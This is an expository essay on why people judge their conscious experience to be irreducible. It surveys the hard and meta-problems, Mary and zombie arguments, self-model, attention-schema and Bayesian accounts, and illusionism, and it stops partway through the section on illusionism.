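# Why people judge their own experience to be irreducible: reductive and non-reductive explanations

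## The intuitions and what it takes to explain them

Phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers also call experience, is the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state such as pain or seeing red. People who reflect on their own experience often judge that no physical description of a brain, however complete, could capture it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why. Some explain the judgement by ordinary mental processes and think it wholly or partly mistaken. Others think people make it because experience is in fact irreducible.

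### A toothache and the hard problem

When someone has a toothache, decay reaches the nerve of a molar, the nerve fires, and signals travel to the brain. She cannot concentrate on her work, chews on the other side, and tells the dentist which tooth it is. A neuroscientist could in principle trace each of these effects to its mechanism. But the tooth also hurts, and it is not obvious which part of the neuroscientist's explanation accounts for the hurting. It seems possible to accept the whole explanation and still wonder why any of it should feel like something.

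The hard problem is to explain why and how physical processes give rise to experience. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named it, contrasted it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) with "easy" problems, such as explaining how a system tells stimuli apart, integrates information, focuses attention, controls its behaviour or reports its own states. These are only relatively easy, since he expected the details to take a century or two, but researchers know what a solution would look like. Each easy problem concerns a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and researchers explain how a system performs a function by finding the mechanism responsible.

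Genes are the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* explains them with a short deduction. A gene is, by definition, the unit of hereditary transmission. Laboratory work shows that regions of DNA are that unit, so genes are regions of DNA. Someone who accepts both steps but complains that nobody has explained how regions of DNA could be genes has misunderstood the word "gene".

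For the toothache, the matching definition would have to define pain by its role, as the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a visit to the dentist. Chalmers thinks this leaves out what needed explaining. Someone can grant that a certain brain state plays this role and still ask why it hurts, without seeming to have misunderstood the word "pain". The philosopher Joseph Levine had already called this an explanatory gap in 1983.

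Some materialists, who hold that the mind is wholly physical, reply that explaining the functions leaves nothing further to explain. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, concedes that his disagreement with them usually comes down to intuition. It seems obvious to him, but not to them, that something is left over. The source of these intuitions therefore matters a good deal to the dispute.

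### Four kinds of intuition

A phenomenal intuition is a disposition to judge that experience is special, for example non-physical or impossible to explain physically. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) calls these dispositions "problem intuitions" and sorts them into four classes. The toothache can illustrate all four.

Explanatory intuitions are about what science can account for. A person in pain who was told everything her nerves and brain are doing would still not see why it hurts. Metaphysical intuitions are about what the pain is. It seems to be something other than a physical process, or something simple and basic that can't be broken down into parts. A person can have the explanatory intuition without the metaphysical one if she is sure that pain is a brain process but has no idea how it could be.

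Knowledge intuitions come in a first-person and a third-person form. In the first-person form, it seems that we can learn some things only by having the experience, so that a dentist who has never had a toothache lacks knowledge that no textbook can supply. In the third-person form, it seems that we cannot find out some things about the experience of others. Thomas Nagel's 1974 example is the bat. A zoologist may know all about a bat's brain and its echolocation and still not know what hunting by echolocation is like for the bat.

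Modal intuitions concern what is possible, or at least conceivable. It seems that somebody could have the same nerve signals and the same wince as a person in pain, yet feel nothing. It also seems that one person might see grass the way another sees blood, without either ever finding out.

Chalmers takes the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions to be the most central. He also lists related intuitions, such as that experience is what makes life worth living or that robots feel nothing, but treats them as peripheral. How many non-philosophers share any of these intuitions is an empirical question.

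An intuition in this sense is only a disposition, so a person can have one and overrule it. A convinced materialist with a toothache may keep feeling that the pain cannot just be neurons while still believing that it is.

### Mary and the zombie

Arguments over these intuitions rely heavily on two stories. Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) introduced Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned about the world outside through a black-and-white television. Science is complete, and she has mastered all of it. She knows every physical fact, which for Jackson includes "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", along with every causal and functional fact that follows from these (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*). Mary can say which wavelengths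 a ripe tomato reflects, how they affect the retina, and how the brain then produces the word "red". Then she leaves the room and, on seeing a tomato, sees red for the first time.

It is natural to say that Mary learns something when she first sees red, because she finds out what it is like to see it. If so, there is a short argument against physicalism, the thesis that everything is physical (the word is now more or less interchangeable with "materialism"). Mary knew all the physical facts while she was in the room but did not know all the facts, so some facts are not physical.

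The idea predates Mary. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows everything about the atoms in ammonia but cannot work out what ammonia smells like. Chalmers mentions someone close to a real Mary, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian sensory biologist who worked on the physiology of colour vision and had no cones in his own retinas.

Physicalists object to different steps of the argument. Some deny that Mary learns any fact when she sees the tomato, and say that at most she gains an ability. Others agree that she learns something, but hold that it is a physical fact she already knew and now grasps in a new way.

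Jackson, who invented the Mary case, later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he concludes that the argument fails and that one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information about our world, despite a "manifest appearance to the contrary". He had given up the argument's conclusion but could still describe the intuition behind it, as one would expect if the intuition and the belief are different things.

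The other story is about a philosophical zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all. Suppose the woman with the toothache has a zombie twin. The twin feels no pain, but it has the same hole in its molar, chews on the other side, telephones the dentist, and says that it is in agony. No one could tell the two apart by brain scan or questioning.

Hardly anyone who uses the story thinks that zombies exist, or even that they could exist under the actual laws of nature. The argument needs less than that:

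1. Zombies are conceivable. One can imagine them in detail without running into a contradiction.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible, meaning that they could have existed in some universe, perhaps one with very different laws.
3. If they are metaphysically possible, then experience is not physical, since a universe could match ours in every physical respect and lack it.

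Saul Kripke described the last step in terms of creation. If God could have made a zombie world, then after making all the physical processes in our world, he had to do something more for anyone to feel anything.

Milder versions serve the same purpose. A partial zombie lacks only some experiences, and an "invert" has different experiences from its physical duplicate, seeing red, for example, where the other sees green. Physicalists' replies are similar to those they give about Mary. Some hold that zombies stop being conceivable once one thinks hard enough. Others grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They point out that one can coherently suppose that water is not H2O, although water could not have been anything else.

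As Chalmers notes, both arguments infer a gap in what exists from a gap in what people can deduce or conceive. Most of the technical dispute has been over whether that inference is legitimate. The premise is itself a judgement that people make, so one can also ask what causes them to make it.

### The meta-problem

The zombie twin says whatever the woman says, so it complains of toothache and, in a conversation about the mind, will also say that no account of its nerves could explain its agony. Given that zombies are possible, the whole physical process that leads her to say this could occur without any experience.

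The meta-problem is the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. According to Chalmers, it is strictly speaking one of the easy problems. When someone says "I can't see how pain could be physical", her report is a piece of behaviour, just as a wince is. If neural or computational mechanisms can explain all human behaviour, which a few dualists would not accept, they can explain this report too. Nobody has yet found the mechanisms, but finding them is a familiar kind of task.

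Spoken reports are the most objective data, but they are only a superficial expression of underlying dispositions, so Chalmers aims to explain those dispositions. He also thinks a full solution should explain why some people lack the intuitions, if any do. In a commentary on his article, Irvine asks for a further explanation, because people may vary both in whether they have an intuition and in whether they treat it as a serious premise in their reasoning.

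Chalmers excludes the quickest answer to the meta-problem, which is that people judge experience to be special because it is special and they have noticed. That sort of answer is fine in other settings, as when we explain that people say the sea is salty because it is and they have tasted it. Here, first, it is not neutral in the dispute, since nobody who thinks experience is an illusion could accept it. Second, it turns the easy problem back into the hard one, because if experience is part of what explains the report, then fully explaining the report requires explaining experience.

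So he asks for a topic-neutral explanation, one that doesn't mention consciousness or equivalent notions such as awareness, subjectivity or qualia (the felt qualities of experience). Explanations in terms of neurons or computations are topic-neutral. So would be an explanation that cites a model the brain keeps of its own states, or the advantage such a model gave our ancestors.

This restricts the vocabulary of the explanation, and it leaves open whether "we judge it because it is true" is correct. One can explain how a person does long division by describing the steps of the computation without mentioning the neurons that carry it out. Similarly, suppose the dualist is right that a non-physical mind drives the body, and that it does so by carrying out some definite computation (in ectoplasm, as Chalmers has it). One could then explain everything the person says by describing the computation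 without mentioning what carries it out. Finding a topic-neutral explanation would therefore not show that experience has no causal role.

Describing the intuitions breaks the restriction to topic-neutral terms, because they are intuitions about experience. Chalmers avoids this problem by asking only why people judge that they have some special property, which they know at first hand and which resists physical explanation. Explaining that judgement is enough to solve the meta-problem, even if the explanation does not show what makes the judgement about experience in particular. Some dualists think that experience acts on the brain in ways no topic-neutral account could capture, and Chalmers allows them to solve the meta-problem by explaining why it has no topic-neutral solution.

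### From Hobbes to the 39 commentaries

Materialists were explaining the intuitions away long before anyone spoke of a meta-problem. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes argued that certain metaphysicians had wrongly inferred that thinking needs no body from the fact that one can consider thinking without considering a body. In 1781 Immanuel Kant attributed the intuition that the self is a simple substance to a "transcendental illusion". U. T. Place argued in 1956 that when people describe how things look or sound to them, they wrongly suppose that they are describing objects on a sort of internal cinema screen. In 1968 David Armstrong compared the mind to a conjuring trick in which a sheet hides a woman's head and the audience, failing to see a head, seems to see a woman without one. He suggested that people similarly go from not noticing that experience is a brain process to seeming to notice that it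 is not one. Daniel Dennett has likened experience to the icons on a computer screen, which help the user although the machine contains no little folders.

Chalmers observes that the people who made such proposals mostly worked in isolation, often without citing each other. His 2018 article collected more than a dozen of the proposals and put the question in terms that both sides could accept, whereas the older tradition had assumed that explaining the intuitions meant explaining them away. The article drew 39 commentaries, which Chalmers (2020) acknowledges in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*. Closer to Truth quotes his breakdown of them. About half discuss possible solutions, about a quarter discuss whether the intuitions are universal, widespread or local to certain cultures, and the remaining quarter discuss illusionism and debunking arguments, which use an explanation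 of the intuitions to discredit them.

### Reductive and non-reductive accounts

A reductive account explains the intuitions without appealing to irreducible experience and treats at least some of them as mistaken. On a non-reductive account, irreducible experience is real and the central intuitions about it are largely correct. Some reductionists say that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, while others identify it with a brain process that introspection misdescribes. Non-reductionists disagree about how experience relates to the brain processes that produce the intuitions. It might merely accompany them, or it might carry them out and so help cause what people say.

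Kvassay (2019), in *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness*, compares two accounts that illustrate how far apart the camps can be. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley think that a robot with the right self-monitoring would form private concepts of its own inner states and be puzzled by them. The Indian thinker Sri Aurobindo holds that matter and consciousness are fundamentally one, and that the ordinary waking mind takes them for opposites because it cannot perceive their unity. Aurobindo is also explaining an error, so an account can correct one of the intuitions and still be non-reductive, as long as it treats consciousness as irreducible.

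Many physicalists take a middle position. They hold that experience is real and that a toothache hurts in the full sense of the word. They also accept much of what the intuitions suggest, including that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable, but they reject the intuition that experience is non-physical. They say that pain and a certain brain state are one thing under two concepts, much as water and H2O are, and that it took empirical work to find this out. Chalmers calls the position "type-B materialism", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as "weak reductionism".

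By the definition above, these physicalists count as reductive, since they do without irreducible experience and treat a central intuition as false. But the label fits them awkwardly, because a reductive explanation would derive experience from physical facts, as we derive facts about genes from facts about DNA, and they offer no such derivation. They say that the pain is the brain state and that no further explanation is due. They especially need an answer to the meta-problem, because they have to explain why a true identity seems so false. Papineau (2019), who holds this position, welcomes the fact that Chalmers now shares his view that explaining the intuitions is the key to the whole subject (*Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*).

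Others doubt that it will help much. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, points out that each of the main positions can explain in its own way why people say what they say about experience. White argues that one must already have taken a position on the hard problem to decide which account is right for any given person. This objection is serious if the accounts differ only in how they describe the same facts. It is somewhat weaker if they lead to different predictions, for instance about which people will have the intuitions or what a machine of a given design would come to say about itself.

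## Accounts based on how a mind represents itself

To find the source of the intuitions, Chalmers suggests imagining a robot that perceives, acts and talks, then looking for something it needs for everyday purposes that would also make it talk about its inner states much as people talk about experience. Several reductive accounts take this approach. They start from an introspective model, a mind's simplified representation of its own states, and trace the intuitions to what the model leaves out or adds.

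### A robot and a tomato

Suppose a robot with a camera picks tomatoes. It has to represent the tomatoes, but it will work better if it also represents some of its own states. If it registers that it is seeing a tomato rather than remembering one, it can reach out without looking again. Chalmers expects any intelligent system to model its own states for reasons like this.

The model can be crude because it only needs to include what helps the robot decide whether to pick. When light falls on the camera, thousands of sensors change their voltage and a long series of calculations follows, but none of this helps with that decision. So the model records that the robot is seeing something red and leaves out how the robot sees it. This is introspective opacity, which means that introspection does not reveal the mechanisms behind a mental state.

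Suppose also that the robot describes the colour of each patch of its image with three numbers, which give the patch's position between red and green, its position between blue and yellow, and its brightness. A ripe tomato might score 0.8 towards red, 0.1 towards yellow and 0.4 for brightness. The scores depend on how the tomato's skin reflects light of different wavelengths, but the robot does not need to know that. It only has to give similar scores to things that affect its camera in similar ways. The colour scales are not connected to the scales it uses for size, position or weight. As far as the robot can tell, then, red is a basic quality that some things have, rather than a kind of shape or movement, or anything else it could describe in physical terms.

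If someone asks the robot why it thinks there is a tomato on the plant, it can cite something round and red. If they ask why it thinks the thing is red, it can answer that it sees red there. But if they ask why it thinks it sees red, it can cite nothing further, because it has no record of what put it in that state. Chalmers argues that if the robot has to justify its claims, it will naturally treat the claim that it sees red as something it knows immediately and as a foundation for the rest.

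The robot can report that red is closer to orange than to green, because it can compare scores. But it can't say what red consists of, because in its model red doesn't consist of anything. If an engineer gives it a complete wiring diagram of itself, it will find voltages and sums but nothing it recognises as red, and it may well conclude that the diagram has left something out. It is then in much the same position as Mary, who has a complete science of colour.

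So far the account covers qualities of objects, such as the red of tomatoes, but the phenomenal intuitions are about experience. The philosopher Derk Pereboom (2011) extends it to experience by supposing that introspection treats mental states as vision treats tomatoes. On his account, introspection has to keep track of which states are alike but has no access to their physical basis, so it represents them as having simple qualities that they do not really have. Richard Hall, writing about colours, called such qualities "dummy properties". The explanation requires only that the system represents things as having these properties, not that anything has them.

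Pereboom's proposal works best if experiences seem to have qualities of their own, and many philosophers now deny that they do. They say that someone who attends closely to the experience of seeing a tomato finds the red of the tomato and an awareness of that red, but no second red belonging to the experience. Chalmers therefore considers a variation in which the introspective model simplifies relations as well as qualities. Seeing a tomato is a complicated causal process involving light, sensors, memory and the control of action. A robot's introspective model could represent this process as a single unanalysed relation, "seeing", between the robot and the red. The robot would then represent its experience as a simple relation to a simple quality, although neither is actually simple.

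Chalmers is not a reductionist, but he published a version of this account in the 1990s and still thinks parts of it are probably right. He can accept it because only the physical mechanisms are opaque to introspection. A dualist can agree that introspection does not reveal these mechanisms and still hold that it shows experience exactly as it is.

### The headless woman

The robot's ignorance of its wiring explains why its states do not seem physical to it. Many people make the stronger claim that their experience seems *not* to be physical. Armstrong tried to explain how people get from the first to the second by comparing it to a conjuring trick in which a sheet over a woman's head makes her seem headless.

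Chalmers objects that this step is far from automatic. When a stranger's head blocks our view of a woman's head, we do not take her to be headless, so the conjuring trick must involve more than concealment. He may also have no idea how his computer carries out its processes, yet they do not strike him as non-physical, so ignorance of the mechanism is not enough to make a process seem non-physical.

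A defender of Armstrong has to explain what the trick adds. Presumably the sheet makes it look as though there is empty space where the head should be, which is positive but misleading evidence that the head is missing. The introspective model would need to do something similar, and primitive qualities are the obvious candidate. The robot's model represents red as a simple quality, separate from every physical scale it has, rather than leaving the nature of red blank.

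However, representing a quality on its own separate scale may not be enough to make it seem irreducible. A shopping robot would represent prices on a scale unrelated to size or weight, but nobody expects it to find money mysterious. This may be because it can justify what it says about prices by citing the label it read, whereas it eventually has no further reason to give for saying that it sees red. If so, the appearance of irreducibility depends on several features of the model together, including opacity.

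### Why beliefs are less puzzling

Chalmers objects to nearly every account of this type that nearly everything it says about introspecting sensations also applies to introspecting beliefs. Most people know that they believe Canberra is in Australia. When asked how they know this, they run out of reasons as fast as the robot does, and they have no more insight into the neurons involved. Yet few people feel that this belief is beyond the reach of science in the way that pain seems to be. Some people report a non-sensory experience of thinking, but such reports are less common, and it is not clear that introspecting a belief always involves such an experience.

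One of several replies is that a mind needs a new set of qualities to represent its sensations but not its beliefs. It can represent its belief that the cat is on the mat as a relation to a cat and a mat, using concepts it already has. This reply suits Pereboom's version, but it is less useful to anyone who thinks that the only red involved in seeing a tomato is the tomato's, because the belief that the tomato is red involves that same red.

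Andy Clark (2000) proposed that people represent a perceptual state as having a quality because they have direct access to which sense they are using. They can tell immediately, for example, that they are seeing something rather than smelling it. Chalmers answers that people can tell just as directly that they believe something rather than merely want it, and he cannot see why access to a sense should make so much more difference than access to an attitude.

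It might also be easier to represent what a belief does. If the introspective model represents a belief partly as something that guides action, the belief will not seem primitive. Or perhaps the strong intuitions arise only when a primitive relation is combined with a primitive quality, as in seeing red.

Chalmers thinks the most promising reply is that people seem to be directly acquainted with their sensations but not with their beliefs. He distinguishes two parts of this apparent acquaintance. A sensation seems immediately present, which could explain why people are so certain that they are having it, and its whole nature seems to be revealed, which could explain why it seems irreducible. This plausibly describes how a toothache differs from a belief about Canberra, but the reductionist must still explain, without mentioning consciousness, why the introspective model represents sensations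 but not beliefs in this way.

The objection shows that a self-model is not enough by itself and that an account must also appeal to something particular about sensation, but it does not refute the whole approach.

### Sloman and Chrisley's robots

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley worked out a design in some detail in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), which Kvassay summarises. They treat the mind as a virtual machine, a system of software-like processes running on the physical brain. Many of its states can exist at once, change independently and interact, so the design allows for a person with two conflicting desires.

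The architecture has three layers. The reactive layer, the oldest and simplest, responds to the environment without representing alternatives. The deliberative layer can reason about things that are absent or have not happened, such as possible future actions. The reflective layer monitors deliberation and redirects it when it stops making progress. If a robot touches a hot stove, the reactive layer withdraws its arm, the deliberative layer plans a route around the stove, and the reflective layer intervenes if the planning keeps repeating the same steps.

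Sloman and Chrisley use the reflective layer to explain why experience seems hard to put into words. A process that observes the robot's other processes might not be connected to the parts that control speech, so the robot could not report what the process detects. Even with a connection, the observed states might be too complex and change too fast for any behaviour to express them fully, much as a commentator cannot describe every movement in a football match. The robot's experience would then be "partly ineffable".

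Their explanation of privacy depends on how the robot acquires its concepts. Engineers can describe its states from outside, by what the parts of its architecture do. But a robot that organises itself will also develop its own categories for its internal states. Suppose that robot A, over years of looking at tomatoes and fire engines, starts sorting some of its internal states into a category C. Nobody taught it C, and C corresponds to nothing in the outside world. C gets its meaning only from its relations to A's other categories, all of which come from A's own history. A can still use the word "red" for the surfaces of tomatoes, as everyone else does, but it can also use the word privately for states of type C.

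According to Sloman and Chrisley, robot A cannot sensibly ask whether robot B has states of type C, because C only makes sense as a way for A's internal sensors to classify A's states. This holds even if B has the same architecture and history as A, and so a matching set of categories. They compare the question to asking whether two places are the same when each belongs to a different frame of reference and the frames are moving relative to each other. For example, a train passenger's seat is where it was an hour ago relative to the carriage but not relative to the track, and there is no further fact about which answer is right. Sloman and Chrisley consider it nonsense to ask whether one person's red is another's green, but people assume the question must have an answer because it is grammatical.

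They conclude that some robots built this way "will discover qualia and be puzzled about them", and that the more intelligent ones should accept this explanation of their puzzlement. Whether real programs behave this way is a separate empirical question.

Chrisley and Sloman later described themselves as "qualia revisionists", who think that qualia may exist without being quite as they seem. Their 2016 paper uses Dennett's list of the properties that believers in qualia usually ascribe to them: being intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediately known. Some of Dennett's arguments conclude that there are no qualia because nothing has these properties. Chrisley and Sloman complain that people rarely state this inference, let alone justify it. It needs justifying because people can be wrong about a thing's properties and still be right that it exists, as they were with whales.

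The design explains the knowledge intuitions well, since it gives each robot concepts that no other robot can share. It has more trouble explaining why beliefs seem less puzzling than sensations. The main task of the reflective layer is to monitor reasoning, so one would expect a robot to form private concepts of its trains of thought as readily as of its sensations, and to be equally puzzled by both. It also isn't obvious why a private state should seem non-physical. Kvassay, who holds a strongly non-reductive view, accepts the architecture but thinks it supplies only "proto-qualia", structures that would become qualia in the presence of irreducible consciousness.

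### Attention as a beam from the eyes

Attention is the process by which a brain gives some signals priority over others. According to the attention schema theory of the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the brain controls attention with the help of a simplified model of it, and awareness is what this model depicts. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, which draws on the theory, explains that the model is easier to predict and control than attention itself. Because the model lacks detail, people cannot introspect it clearly, and they come to think of awareness as something like a fluid that flows out of the eyes and into the world.

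Chalmers considers this a version of his own idea about primitive relations, in which a complicated relation of attention is represented as a simple relation of awareness. He has two reservations. First, people find the idea of unconscious perception surprising whether or not attention is involved, which suggests to him that the model covers all perception, and perhaps all mental representation. Second, Graziano sometimes says that the model depicts awareness as "ethereal", but he does little to explain why it would.

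Unlike most accounts of the intuitions, this one has an experimental programme. If people have a simplified model of attention, they may apply it to others as well as themselves, so experimenters can study how people treat someone else's gaze. Scientific American's *When Our Gaze Is a Physical Force* notes that many children and some adults believe that seeing involves something leaving the eyes. Graziano asked 724 people directly whether eyes can exert a force on things, and according to IFLScience only 5 per cent said yes.

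His group then gave 157 people a task that did not mention the question. Each person saw a picture of a paper tube standing on a table and used the keyboard to tilt it until they judged that it was about to fall. The face of a man called Kevin appeared at one side, and the instructions did not explain why. *Implicit biases about invisible forces that project from the eyes*, by Kean, Webb and colleagues, explains that the researchers randomly varied which side Kevin was on, whether he wore a blindfold, whether the tube tilted towards or away from him, and which of four sizes it was. When Kevin's eyes were open, people judged that the tube could lean further towards him than away from him before it fell, as though his gaze were gently holding it up. *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam* (2019) concludes that people automatically and unknowingly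 model vision as a beam coming out of the eyes.

*The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* suggests another explanation, that people might apply a model of their own body and its possible actions to the scene. It adds that variations on the experiment could test this, because gaze should always push if the beam account is right. In related brain scans, watching someone look at an object produced activity in motion-sensitive regions similar to that produced by real motion. The Psychologist reports that sceptics suggested participants were merely imagining the person reaching for the object. In *Visual motion assists in social cognition*, Guterstam and Graziano (2020) conceded that the earlier studies were only correlational. They added motion too faint to notice between pictured faces and objects, and found that it altered people's judgements about what others were attending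 to.

The most recent test uses the motion aftereffect, the illusion in which still rocks seem to drift upwards after someone stares at a waterfall. *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze* predicts that if the brain represents gaze as movement towards an object, even a still picture of someone looking should make later motion seem to go the other way. In *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect occurs only along the line of sight, as it should if the brain represents gaze as something like a beam.

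Participants saw a drawing of a face looking at a tree for 1.5 seconds, then a square of 400 moving dots for one second. Up to 30 per cent of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and participants judged which way the dots were going overall. The square appeared at five different heights in five experiments, and five more repeated these with the face blindfolded. When the square was on the face's line of sight, without the blindfold, 1.36 per cent of the dots had to move in the direction of the gaze before the motion looked balanced, a moderate effect by convention (d = 0.48). At the other four heights, and in all five blindfold experiments, the average did not differ reliably from zero.

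These results are suggestive but not strong. Each experiment recruited about 100 people online, and the researchers excluded an average of 47 per cent of them, mostly for doing badly at the task. They set the exclusion criteria in advance, and an earlier study had excluded a similar share. A bigger concern is that they tested each average against zero. On the line of sight, the average was 1.36 per cent with the eyes open and 0.55 per cent with the blindfold. The difference of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.56, so chance could easily have produced it.

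If the effect is real, it would show that people have a simplified and physically false model of *other people's* attention. Graziano's theory also requires that people apply such a model to themselves, and participants in these experiments weren't asked about their own experience. This model also seems to be the wrong sort to produce the intuition that experience is non-physical, since a beam that can hold up a paper tube is physical, even if odd. And nearly everyone rejects the beam when asked about it directly, whereas many people who consider their own experience carefully still think it is special. The experiments make it more believable that brains use crude models of mental processes, but the claim that such a model gives rise to the hard problem remains a conjecture.

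### Bayesian versions

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) tries to show why a purely physical system would come to believe in non-physical facts. He imagines designing a robot to look for objects such as mushrooms. The robot stores probabilities for claims about its surroundings and has to update them when its light sensors produce a signal. This is difficult because different situations can produce the same signal. For example, a red cube in white light may affect the sensors exactly as a white cube in red light does.

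The designers could make the robot respond to this signal by always assigning a high probability to a red cube, since white light is more common. But then it would forget that somebody had just switched on a red lamp. It does better to store how likely the signal is in each situation and apply Bayes' theorem:

new probability of a situation = (probability of the signal in that situation × old probability of the situation) ÷ overall probability of the signal

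Suppose the robot has seen the lamp and gives a probability of 0.5 to a white cube in red light, 0.1 to a red cube in white light and 0.4 to there being no cube. If the signal has a probability of 0.9 with either cube and zero with none, its overall probability is 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54. When the signal arrives, the probability of the white cube rises to about 0.83 and that of the red cube to about 0.17. The robot has learned that there is a cube, and it keeps the information from the lamp, since it still treats the white cube as five times as likely as the red one.

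To make this calculation, the robot needs a probability for the signal itself, and it has to become certain of the signal when it arrives. The signal is a complicated electrochemical event, and a robot that hunts mushrooms should not have to know electrochemistry. Schwarz proposes giving the robot a set of bare tags, such as "A", "B" and "C", and making it certain of the right one whenever a given signal arrives. If engineers later fit sensors with a different chemistry, they can connect them to the same tags without changing the database. The tags have no logical connection with any physical claim the robot can consider, so even if it learned electrochemistry, it could be certain of "A" and still be unsure what was happening in its wires.

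Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, proposed that an experience need not make anyone certain of anything. A glimpse of a tablecloth in poor light might raise the probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6. If one looks again from the same place and has the same experience, the probability should change little, because the second look provides hardly any new information. An equally unclear look from another angle should count for more. To respond correctly, a system must keep track of which experiences it has had as well as how probable green has become, which Schwarz's tags allow the robot to do.

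*From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (Schwarz 2019) applies the design to people. Schwarz suggests that evolution arrived at the same method, so that each perception leads the brain to treat as certain, in its model of the world, something that no physical fact seems to settle. Such a creature would tend to think that perception gives it direct access to special facts. It could conceive of all the physical facts staying the same while the special ones were different or absent, as in the zombie and invert cases. If it supposed that others had such facts too, it would conclude that it could never check what theirs were like.

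Real tags would need more structure than "A" and "B". An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has more possible states than anyone could list (a one followed by a million zeros), so the visual system has to compress the signal into edges, shapes, movements and colours before passing it on. The format should also allow a quick response, so that someone can duck a flying rock before thinking about what kind of rock it is. Schwarz suggests that the brain reuses some of these features in its model of outside objects, which would explain why colours seem to be on the surfaces of things.

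This helps with both earlier objections. Armstrong needed people to slip from not seeing a connection between experience and the brain to seeming to see that there is none. Schwarz's system needs no such slip, because the tags and the physical facts are independent in the model from the start. Beliefs are also less puzzling, because the tags enter where the senses feed the model, and a belief about Canberra belongs to the rest of the model.

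Schwarz also tries to explain an intuition that points the other way. He imagines a world physically like this one in which seeing a red flower feels the way burning one's fingers does here, and vice versa. The world seems conceivable, but it also seems strange, as if the burning sensation were about damage to fingers and did not belong with flowers. If brain and experience were connected only by brute laws, we would not expect this strangeness. It makes more sense on Schwarz's account, where the whole purpose of a sensory tag is to change what the system believes about things such as its fingers.

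The argument is about good design, and evidence from the brain would be needed to show that people are built this way. Certainty about a tag also might not feel, or even seem to feel, like anything. A bank's computer is in effect certain of millions of transaction numbers that it cannot derive from physics, and it shows no sign of being puzzled by them. Schwarz can reply that the computer does not use the numbers to learn about its surroundings and does not reflect on how it perceives. This may explain why it has no view about its numbers, but it is less clear whether a computer with those abilities would think of the numbers as qualities.

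Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, give a related explanation that relies more on a theory of the brain. They take the brain to be a hierarchy of inferences, with raw stimulation at the bottom and conclusions about the world at the top, and argue that familiar evolutionary pressures may lead it to represent some inferences in the middle as especially certain. Someone in a room with odd lighting may be sure that the tablecloth looks red without being sure that it is red. If she can notice that her certainty about how the cloth looks does not settle what color it is, she has begun to separate experience from the world. According to Clark and colleagues, advanced agents go on to represent these middle-level inferences as irreducibly special, and become more and more puzzled by them. On this account, puzzlement requires both the certainty and the ability to notice that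 it does not extend to the world, so a simpler creature with the same perceptual system might never have the intuition that its experience is irreducible.

Schwarz calls the appearance of special, non-physical properties an illusion, but he doesn't think people are wrong to say they are in pain. He imagines Bob, a member of a wholly physical community, who burns his fingers and says the sentence his community uses when the corresponding tag is set. If pressed, Schwarz would say that Bob's sentence is true, because Bob is in the state in which the rules of his language allow him to say it. In a strict philosophical sense, the sentence may be neither true nor false, because it makes no claim about the physical world and there is no other world for it to describe.

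## Illusionism, or the claim that phenomenal experience does not exist

Schwarz would count Bob's "I am in pain" as true. Strong illusionists could accept nearly all of his account of why Bob says it, but they hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. On their view, Bob's burnt fingers cause no felt pain of the kind that raises the hard problem. Only a small minority of theorists are illusionists. Chalmers is not one of them, though he says he would be if he were a materialist.

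### What illusionists deny and what they keep

The philosopher Keith Frankish gave illusionism its current name. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) introduces the view through an analogy with psychokinesis, the power to move things by thought alone. Suppose a man appears to bend spoons this way. Scientists could accept that he has this power and look for unknown forces. They could accept that he bends the spoons but explain it by something familiar, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that he does no such thing and try to find out how the trick works. Theorists of consciousness have the same three options. Dualists accept phenomenal experience as real and expand science to account for it, while most physicalists accept it as real and try to explain it with existing science. Illusionists deny that it is real and try to explain why it seems to be.

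Illusionists deny that experiences have "feels", the qualities that many philosophers think make it like something to taste coffee. They accept that people taste coffee, enjoy it and can tell it from tea. On Frankish's account, the senses produce physical states that carry information about the coffee and affect mood, memory and behaviour. Introspection gives a partial and distorted view of these states, and misrepresents some of their physical properties as feels. He calls these physical properties "quasi-phenomenal". Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever property of a visual state normally makes introspection represent a reddish feel. It may be an untidy pattern of neural activity, with nothing reddish about it. François Kammerer, another defender of the view, grants that something happens in our brains when we remember the taste of a madeleine or look at a field of rapeseed in flower. He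 denies only that it is the felt experience we seem to have.

Frankish denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. Since it is all that zombies lack, he accepts that in this sense we are all zombies. But he rejects the usual view that zombies have no inner life. He thinks that having an inner life consists in being aware of one's sensory states, and zombies are aware of theirs in the same way we are, because they have the same introspective mechanisms. In that functional sense, it is like something to be a zombie. He says that people who imagine otherwise are imagining a creature with different introspective abilities.

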